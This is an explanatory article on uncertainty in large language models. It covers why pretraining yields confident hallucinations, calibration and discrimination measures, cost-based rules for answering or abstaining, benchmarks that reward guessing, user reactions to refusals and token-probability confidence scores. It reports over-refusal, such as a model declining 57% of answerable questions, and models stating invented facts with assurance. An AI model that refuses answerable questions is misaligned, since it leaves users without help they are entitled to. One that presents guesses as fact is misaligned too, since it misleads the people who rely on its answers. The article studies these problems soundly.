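# Handling uncertainty in large language models: how to make answers more reliable, and what refusals cost

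## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text. It answers questions fluently, usually in the same assured tone whether the answer is right or wrong. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, and got three different wrong expansions rather than an "I don't know".

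Researchers who study uncertainty try to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, and use the estimate to decide whether the system should give the answer or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer because the answer may well be wrong. It also withholds some answers that would have been right.

### From a question to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, describe the procedure. The program splits the question into tokens, turns them into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of neural-network layers. Out comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the chance that this token comes next. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

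p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given the question and all the tokens before it.

The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling can give different answers to the same question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the Nature paper, reports a test in which an open-source model was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if the date was known. It replied "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all incorrect. Always picking the most probable token would have produced the same date each time, but the probabilities would have been just as spread out.

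A language model can spread its probability over several wordings without being uncertain about the fact they express. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". A model might split its probability among these three answers and have no doubt about the city. A model can also put nearly all its probability on one wrong answer.

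### Where the uncertainty comes from

A language model is often uncertain because it lacks knowledge. When Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, it answered 6. The correct digit is 5, and more training data or a calculator would have corrected the error. Other questions have no answer. When the same group asked for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional, the model named a book that does not seem to exist. Asked how confident it was, it apologized and gave a second title, which belongs to a real book by someone else.

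Questions can also be ambiguous. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", which has no single right answer until someone specifies the watermelon. Some outcomes are random. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the example of a fair coin toss, for which no amount of extra data supports a better forecast than 50% heads.

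Textbooks divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that nobody can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as one learns more. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey, calls this division too crude for language models and argues for sorting uncertainty by its source instead. Ambiguity, for example, fits this division poorly. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classifies it as aleatoric because a model can have the answer and still produce several valid replies to an unclear question, but asking the user one clarifying question may remove the ambiguity.

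Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, let the line depend on what further information one can obtain. (Even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who has the coin's full physical state.) They measure the reducible part as a fall in entropy. Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have half each. The part that a clarification C can remove is

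I = H(answer | question) − average of H(answer | question, C)

Suppose a user asks "When did the war end?" and a model is split evenly between 1918 and 1945. The entropy of its answer is one bit, and it drops to zero once the user names the war, so all of this uncertainty is reducible. A prediction of a fair coin toss also has one bit of entropy, but nothing the user adds can reduce it. A measure of total uncertainty would give both cases the same score, although asking the user helps only in the first.

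Low entropy also doesn't mean that a question has a settled answer. Beigi and colleagues point out that models may answer "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" with high confidence, though nobody can know the answer.

### Abstention and safety refusal

A model may also decline a request because its developers trained it to treat such requests as harmful. This is a safety refusal. It can sound just like an abstention ("I can't help with that"), but the reason for it is unrelated to uncertainty, so it would be right even if the model could answer correctly.

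*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched prompts to compare the two kinds of refusal. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. The request is unanswerable if the target is invented and improper if the target is real and sensitive. Each pair has two near-identical control prompts that a model should answer. The analysis covered six models and 213 of these four-prompt sets.

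Inside the networks, the shift from "answer" to "decline" pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of prompt, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement (1 would mean identical directions). A simple classifier trained on the internal signals of safety refusal identified abstention with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstention identified safety refusal with only 58 to 63% accuracy. Signals specific to each kind emerged mainly in the later layers. The prompt sets are more clear-cut than what users ordinarily send, because Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models declined and answered as intended, and their unanswerable prompts mostly concern things that do not exist rather than real facts that a model lacks.

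A raw count of refusals therefore mixes two behaviours that can't be told apart by wording alone. A model can also abstain without saying "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025) is a test built on questions that models should not answer directly. Under its grading instructions, a reply also counts as abstention if it points out a problem in the question, but not if it answers the question as written without enough caveats.

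### Four measures on ten questions

A confidence score is any number given to an answer that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The table below uses invented data and lists ten questions, whether each was answered correctly, and three alternative confidence scores for each answer.

| Question | Answer | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Peru | right | 80% | 70% | 99% |
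| Author of *Middlemarch* | right | 80% | 70% | 99% |
| Chemical symbol for tin | right | 80% | 70% | 99% |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | right | 80% | 70% | 99% |
| Birthday of a town councillor | wrong | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Longest river in France | right | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Inventor of the safety pin | right | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Height of a minor peak | right | 60% | 70% | 99% |
| Opening year of a village school | wrong | 60% | 70% | 90% |
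| Title of an obscure thesis | wrong | 60% | 70% | 90% |

**Calibration** means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. Similarly, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Score A is calibrated because four of the five answers at 80% are right, and three of the five at 60%. Score B is also calibrated, since it gives every answer 70% and seven of the ten are right. But score B can't be used to pick out the errors, because it is the same for the three wrong answers as for the seven right ones.

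**Discrimination** is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. Under score A, the right answer is ahead in 8 pairs, level in 10 and behind in 3, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or about 0.62. Score B ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as chance. Score C gets a perfect 1 even though it is terribly calibrated, with none of its answers at 90% being right. With enough questions whose answers are known, a developer could correct score C's calibration by relabelling its 90% as something near zero. Relabelling can't improve score B's ranking, because score B carries no information about which answers are wrong.

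**Coverage** is the share of questions the system answers, and the **selective error rate** is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system answers only when score A exceeds 70%, coverage falls from 100% to 50% and the selective error rate falls from 30% to 20%. The system avoids two errors but also withholds three correct answers, a loss known as over-abstention. With score C and a cut-off of 95%, coverage is 70% and none of the answers given are wrong. With score B, the system gives either all ten answers or none, whatever the cut-off.

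The measures need reading together. A system that answers only its one safest question can show a selective error rate of zero. And Kalai and colleagues note that a model which is wrong every time, and attaches 0% to every answer, has no calibration error at all. (Ten questions are far too few to estimate any of these quantities in practice.)

### Why pretraining produces confident errors

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then adjust it in later stages, together called post-training, to follow instructions and make fewer mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove that errors in the text cannot fully explain a pretrained model's errors, because pretraining pushes the model towards error even when every statement in the text is true.

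Their argument turns generation into classification. Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid statements V and errors E. The training text follows a distribution p that puts no probability on errors. The model has its own distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ puts on E. Now consider a task that looks easier, which is to label a given statement as valid or not. Half the test items come from p and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a statement valid if p̂ gives it more than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Writing err_iiv for the misclassification rate on this "is-it-valid" task, the theorem is

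err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from considering both kinds of misclassification. An error that the classifier wrongly accepts has more than 1/|E| of the model's probability but weighs only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it counts at least double when the model generates text. A valid statement that the classifier wrongly rejects has at most 1/|E| of the model's probability. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training text gives them. If δ is small, the model's total for the rejected statements is also close to the training text's total. Only a few of the rejected statements can be valid, and each has so little of the model's probability that most of the model's total for rejected statements must go to errors.

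δ should be small after pretraining. Suppose the accepted statements make up 80% of the training text and the model gives them a total probability of 70%. Scaling their probability up would improve the fit, and training that has converged should already have made such a simple improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the meaning of answers. They sampled many answers per question from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models with pretraining only were well calibrated when they replied in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning (training on rewards) broke the calibration, and so did having the model write out its reasoning before answering.

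Statements are hard for a model to classify as valid or invalid when they follow no pattern, or when the model is a poor fit for the pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can separate valid spellings from invalid ones. Counting the letters in a word also follows a pattern, but a model that receives its input as tokens is poorly suited to it. Birthdays follow no pattern, and a person's name doesn't reveal the date, so a model has no basis for an answer unless the date was in its training text.

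For such arbitrary facts Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound, from the facts that occur exactly once in training. The idea goes back to Alan Turing: the share of a sample that consists of things seen once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If many birthdays turn up only once, many more must be missing altogether. For a missing birthday the model's output cannot depend on the true date, so one may imagine somebody drawing the date after training has ended. Averaged over those draws, any is-it-valid classifier does no better on it than a coin toss. Doubling that error, as the theorem allows, gives with at least 99% probability

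err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate (the share of training examples whose question occurs once with an answer), N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. In round terms, if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. With 100 million examples the middle terms cost about two percentage points and leave 18%, less δ. With one million they leave only about 8%, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data. For country capitals, which every large corpus repeats many times, sr is close to zero and the bound has no force. Models rarely get those wrong.

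The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes a model that nearly meets the bound. This model memorises every answer in the training data. For an unseen person, it abstains as often as the training text does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. If the text nearly always follows "her birthday is" with a date, so does the model. It has learned the form and assured tone of the sentence, but not the fact. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not fix this, because a calibrated model uses the phrase as often as the text does, whether or not it has learned the answer.

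### What the bound assumes

The singleton bound assumes that the training data contain no errors and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is drawn at random, independently of all the others. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the data contain falsehoods, facts have several wordings or users ask different questions. Dropping the independence assumption may not add errors, because real facts are often related and one can sometimes be worked out from another. The earlier version of the theory, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), likewise applies only to facts whose truth nobody could work out from the training data.

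Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, study what happens when unseen statements do have some structure. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Increasing that share led to more correct discoveries. Both hallucinations and new truths come from the probability a model assigns to statements absent from its training data.

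Direct tests of the bound are still small. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple word-pair models on film records and found that the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50% as the singleton share went from 0 to 100%. The bound permits hallucination to rise less than the singleton share because miscalibration rose as well. They then deliberately worsened calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in the fine-tuning of T5-Small, a small language model, on synthetic biographies. This cut hallucination by roughly 40%. On two GPT-2 models, late repetition backfired and early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8 to 10%. The direction of the effect supports the theory, but its size may well not carry over to large models.

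The theorem constrains a system only when δ is small. Software that answers every prompt with "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is large and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. A useful system would give the birthdays it has learned and abstain on the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that models after post-training should be poorly calibrated. This is compatible with wanting calibrated confidence scores, because "calibrated" has two meanings. In the table, calibration compares the scores with how often the answers are right, while δ compares the model's output with the training text at a single cut-off. (Even a model that gives every statement the same probability has δ = 0, much as score B is calibrated without being informative.) A system can have a large δ because it abstains where the training text would have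 a date, and still attach calibrated percentages to the answers it gives.

Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the central assumptions of the 2023 theory, under which nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They show that any model that assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. In that setting, a model can avoid these errors by keeping to statements in its training data, which can include abstentions.

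A separate family of proofs uses the theory of computation to construct, for any given model, inputs on which it must fail. Journalists have cited these as evidence that hallucinations "can't be stopped". *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that such inputs always exist but can be made rare enough not to matter. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because grading rewards guessing.

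## Weighing wrong answers against refusals

Whether guessing pays depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Give a correct answer the value 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. An answer with probability p of being correct is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L), which is therefore the confidence threshold, t. At L = 1, one mistake cancels one correct answer, and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. L = 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and L = 9 raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues note that a reward can create the same incentive as a penalty: if an exam gives nothing for a wrong answer and 75% credit for a blank, guessing pays only above 75%. (The preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its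 own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.)

Abstaining is seldom free, because the user still needs an answer. If each abstention costs a, the system should answer when p − (1 − p)L is greater than −a, which means

p > (L − a)/(1 + L)

With L = 3 and a = 0.6, the threshold falls from 75% to 60%. Once the penalty for a refusal equals the penalty for a mistake, the threshold is zero and the system should always answer.

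The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived it for pattern-recognition systems, which assign an input to a class or reject it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 0 to a correct decision, 1 to an error and c to a rejection, so the rule is to decide when p exceeds 1 − c. In the notation above, an error loses 1 + L compared with a correct answer, and an abstention loses 1 + a. Scaling the loss from an error to 1 gives c = (1 + a)/(1 + L), so 1 − c equals the threshold above.

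No other rule does better, as swapping two questions shows. If a system answers a question it has a 60% chance of getting right and abstains on one with an 80% chance, answering the second instead of the first would lower the expected number of errors without changing coverage. The system also doesn't need exact probabilities. With a threshold of 80%, it answers whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

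Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that Chow's rule, which uses a single threshold for all classes, is optimal only if the probabilities are exact. If a system is overconfident about one class of input and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too much of the first and rejects too much of the second. They gave each class its own threshold and tested this on satellite-style images of farmland with five kinds of ground cover. Accuracy was higher than with a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%, though they tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they used for scoring. A developer whose model is overconfident about, say, drug doses but not about geography could likewise set a separate threshold for each.

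### Putting a price on an error and on a refusal

L and a are both measured in correct answers, and they vary from task to task. Kalai and colleagues, for example, contrast inventing the expansion of an acronym with inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They also observe that OpenAI's guidelines for its own models only rank the outcomes: a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Developers therefore have to choose values for L and a themselves.

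In an invented example, a shop's help bot saves the customer ten minutes with a correct answer, which counts as 1. A wrong answer wastes five minutes (0.5) if the customer notices the error. If the customer misses it, the result is a wrong order, which wastes a hundred minutes (10). If customers notice 80% of errors, the average loss from a wrong answer is L = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4, and the threshold is 71% when abstaining has no penalty. If they notice 95%, L drops to just under 1 and the threshold to 49%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on who checks the answers.

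People do not reliably catch a system's wrong answers. In *Know What Not To Know* (2023), 108 participants labelled sentences about jackets and laptops with the help of a system that suggested labels. They did significantly worse when it suggested a wrong label than when it abstained.

The harm from a refusal depends on what the customer does next. In the table, L stays at 2.4, and a customer who goes without an answer counts as zero.

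| What the customer does after a refusal | Cost of the refusal (a) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Goes without an answer | 0 | 71% |
| Spends two minutes rephrasing, then gives up | 0.2 | 65% |
| Asks another chatbot, which is right half the time | 0.7 | 50% |
| Gets the right answer from staff after a four-minute wait | −0.6 | 88% |

In the third row, the other chatbot is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 2.4 = −0.7, so refusing sends the customer somewhere worse than nowhere. In the last row, a is negative because the refusal leads to help, which makes it worth abstaining more often. (This is also why systems can do better by asking, searching or handing over than by a bare refusal.)

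Courts have ordered lawyers to pay for AI errors in their filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings, mostly fake citations. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, according to the vendor Vaquill. Penalties vary widely. A magistrate judge in Delaware issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A federal court in Oregon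 imposed more than $100,000 in penalties (heise online, *AI hallucinations in court*).

Converting a sanction into L also requires the value of a correct citation and the chance that a false one leads to a penalty. Suppose a correct citation saves $50 of a lawyer's time and one invented citation in twenty ends in a sanction. A $3,000 sanction then means an expected loss of $150 per invented citation, so L is 3 and the threshold is 75%. With a $39,000 sanction, L is 39 and the threshold is 97.5%. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, and the database can't supply a better one because it omits false citations that nobody noticed. L is far smaller for a lawyer who looks up every citation before filing, since a false one then wastes only the time spent looking for it.

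### Two OpenAI models on the same test

SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives results for two of the company's 2025 models, and GPT-5-thinking-mini is the newer one. The last column below gives the score per 100 questions at L = 1 if abstaining scores zero.

| System | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at L = 1 |
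|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 52 | 26 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 1 | 75 | −51 |
| A system that never answers | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

By accuracy, o4-mini wins. Per 100 questions, the newer model gives up 2 correct answers, avoids 49 errors and abstains 51 more times, so its advantage is

49L − 2 − 51a

If refusals carry no penalty, this is positive for any L above 2/49, or about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice only if an error does almost no harm. At L = 1, the result reverses only if the penalty for each refusal exceeds 47/51, or about 0.92, which is nearly the penalty for an error.

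Both models still score below a system that never answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini has more wrong answers than right ones, so at L = 1 it should have abstained even more often, provided it could tell which answers to withhold. A small penalty a for each refusal would put it ahead. Per 100 questions, the system that never answers would lose 100a points, while GPT-5-thinking-mini would lose 52a on top of its existing 4-point deficit, so it scores higher once a exceeds 4/48, or about 0.08. For o4-mini, a must exceed 0.52.

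The ratio of errors avoided to correct answers lost, here 49 to 2 or about 25 to 1, is a handy way to compare any two systems. Suppose a more cautious system avoids E errors and loses C correct answers. The change is worth making if

E/C > (1 + a)/(L − a)

provided that L is greater than a. When abstaining is free, the right-hand side is 1/L. In the table of ten questions in the previous section, answering only when score A exceeded 70% avoided two errors and lost three correct answers. The ratio is 0.67, so this cut-off pays only if L is above 1.5.

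GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini may differ in knowledge, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues came closer by rerunning the test on one model, GPT-5-mini, with two prompts. With the plain question, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to 63.2%. With a prompt saying that only correct answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, it answered nearly everything, getting 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining therefore avoided about 56 errors per 100 questions and lost about 6 correct answers. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so withholding them scores better at any L above roughly 0.1.

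Withholding a set of answers can be worthwhile overall even when withholding some of them is not. Suppose a system withholds 40 answers, of which 30 would have been wrong. It avoids three wrong answers for each correct one it loses, which is worthwhile if L is above 1/3. But if eight of the ten most confident answers in that set were correct, withholding those ten is worthwhile only if L is above 4. A developer should therefore check the answers just below the confidence threshold as well as the total.

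### Why benchmarks reward guessing

A benchmark that reports accuracy alone gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. This is the case L = 0, with a threshold of zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, because an abstention always scores zero and at least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct.

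Their survey covers ten popular benchmarks drawn from four leaderboards. The preprint lists nine of them as giving no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams; SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes its tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Language-model graders add to the problem because they sometimes mark long, wrong answers as correct.

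The survey is small and mostly reflects the leaderboards of June 2025. It also leaves out less prominent tests that reward abstention. One of these, on the safety leaderboard of Stanford's HELM project, includes a question about which of two people seen fleeing a bombing planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Penalties for wrong answers are decades old in human exams. India's engineering and medical entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Some language-model benchmarks now penalize errors too, but Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more of them will achieve little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

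A useful safeguard can appear to make a model worse when only accuracy is measured. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple one on SimpleQA, in which the model answers each question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers before and after the change. The shares of wrong answers and the ratios are calculated from the rounded scores the researchers published.

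| Model | Correct | Wrong | Errors avoided per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | about 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | about 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | about 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | about 3.3 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time. At L = 1, however, it improved all four scores. The case for the check is weakest for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four, where it improves the score only if L is above about 0.5. At L = 3, Gemini 3 Pro would score −13 per 100 questions without the check, which is worse than refusing every question, and +34 with it.

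None of this measures how strongly leaderboards influence what developers build. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so the incentive to guess can't be the only one developers respond to.

### Will users accept refusals?

The commercial objection is that people want answers, so a company whose assistant often says "I don't know" will lose them to one whose assistant always answers. According to Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), AI companies could do more to limit hallucination but put speed and scale first. In terms of the decision rule, the objection is that a is large.

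The best behavioural data come from Kireyev (2026, *RAW*), who studied the chat logs of 15 models in public use. Because models sample their output, the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users wrote again after a refusal and after an answer, and had enough data to do this for 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no distinguishable effect.

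The study covers only prompts that a moderation filter had found at least slightly risky, so most of the refusals were probably safety refusals. Someone whose dubious request is refused may react differently from someone who asks for a date that the model doesn't know. Sending another message also doesn't necessarily mean the user was satisfied. For one model the estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the refused request.

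Taken at face value, the figures still show roughly how much a lost conversation must be worth to reverse the SimpleQA comparison at L = 1. A refusal would have to do as much harm as losing 0.92 correct answers. If 17 in 100 refusals end the conversation, the rest of that conversation must be worth more than five correct answers. If only 3 in 100 do, it must be worth about thirty. Wrong answers also drive users away, which raises L, but Kireyev's method doesn't measure that effect.

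Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied refusals for lack of knowledge. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, and each question came with a correct answer, a hallucination or a refusal. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, satisfaction with a bare refusal was about 1.2. A short reason, such as not having found enough information, raised this to 1.9 when two of the 18 responses were refusals. When four were refusals, giving a reason made no significant difference.

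If satisfaction were the right measure of value, a would be greater than L and a system should always answer. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on people's ratings may reward guessing. The ratings would then create the same incentive as an accuracy-only benchmark. Kireyev cites an earlier analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' replies. In that analysis, refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary replies.

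Refusals had less effect on participants' overall rating of the system, which did not differ significantly between systems that refused 0%, 11% and 22% of the time. Only people who strongly disliked ambiguity gave the systems that refused lower ratings. Participants also rated those systems' answers no more accurate than those of the system that never refused. They had no reason to rate them higher in this experiment, because half of the answers were wrong in every condition, so the refusals removed correct answers and errors in equal numbers. A system that refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong would have got a larger share of its answers right. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged systems that withheld predictions on uncertain cases to be just as competent and trustworthy as systems that predicted every case. Their own participants also had nothing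 at stake, since they did not have to act on an answer and then discover that it was false.

Some complaints about refusals are justified. Nahar and colleagues cite a benchmark on which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate among the answers it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. A better confidence score or a lower threshold can reduce unnecessary refusals without requiring a system to answer everything. The threshold can also differ between products. A general chatbot might answer at 40% confidence, while Nahar and colleagues suggest that medical and legal systems should refuse when the evidence is weak, even if this leaves users dissatisfied.

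The two costs fall on different people, which is a harder problem for any company. The company loses immediately when a user leaves after a refusal. The user often bears the cost of a wrong answer, perhaps months later, and in the court cases above the lawyers paid. Suppose an error costs the company 0.2 and the user a further 2.8, while a refusal costs the company 0.3 and the user nothing. If the company counts only its own losses, it should answer everything, because a refusal costs it more than an error. Once the user's losses are included, L is 3 and a is 0.3, so the system should abstain below 68%.

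## Reading confidence from a single answer

The decision rule needs an estimate of p, the chance that an answer is correct. The confidence scores that take the least compute work from one generated answer. Some use only the text that any chatbot returns. Others need the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, or the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next.

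*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits two 2022 papers, by Kadavath and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, with showing that models can express calibrated confidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) then showed that the model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training. Users normally get the post-trained model, so a developer has to measure any confidence score again on that model.

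### Token probabilities

A score built from token probabilities requires no extra model calls if the interface returns them. Programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Every extra token lowers the product, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones. Length normalization corrects for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. Some developers use the lowest single token probability instead, because averaging over a long sentence can hide one doubtful name.

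All these scores can be low when a model is unsure only about how to word its answer. In an invented example, a model is practically certain that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. Its reply could open with "Alexander" (40%), "It" (25%), "Fleming" (20%) or "Penicillin" (15%). It writes "It was Alexander Fleming", whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.25, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. When asked who designed an obscure town hall, the same model is split evenly between two first names. It wrongly answers "William Harris", whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90.

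| Score | Formula | "It was Alexander Fleming" (right) | "William Harris" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logarithms | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −1.67 | −0.80 |
| The same, as a probability | p₁ × … × pₙ | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Length-normalized | (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Lowest token | smallest pᵢ | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Only the mean ranks the right answer higher. The word "It" lowers that answer's score the most, although it has nothing to do with who discovered penicillin. The probabilities of all the wordings that name Fleming would add up to nearly 1, but a single answer doesn't show the other wordings. Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings does, but it takes more compute. Asking for the name alone is a remedy that takes little compute.

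With short answers, the first token may be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, skip openings such as "Answer:" and take the 100 most probable candidates for the first token with any content. Their score is

1 − H/log 100

where H is the entropy of those candidates. It is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. On two trivia tests and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, its mean AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for percentages that the models stated in words. It also matched a method that needed ten additional answers. But it can't flag a false name to which the model gives nearly all its probability, and Gabriel and Wang didn't test long answers or large models. Wording can mislead it too: if "It" counts as content, the penicillin answer scores 0.71 and the town hall answer 0.85.

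Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because each option is a single letter. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used them to test GPT-4o and three open models of 27 to 235 billion parameters, all without reasoning. The probability of the chosen letter had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and test, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated percentages.

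Reasoning models write a long derivation before they answer, so their first token is part of the derivation. For these models, the first-token scores in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore don't measure the probability of the final answer. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) describes a score that multiplies only the probabilities of the final answer's tokens. But once a derivation has reached "so x = 42", the model is almost certain to give "42" as its final answer, so this score will be high even if the derivation is wrong.

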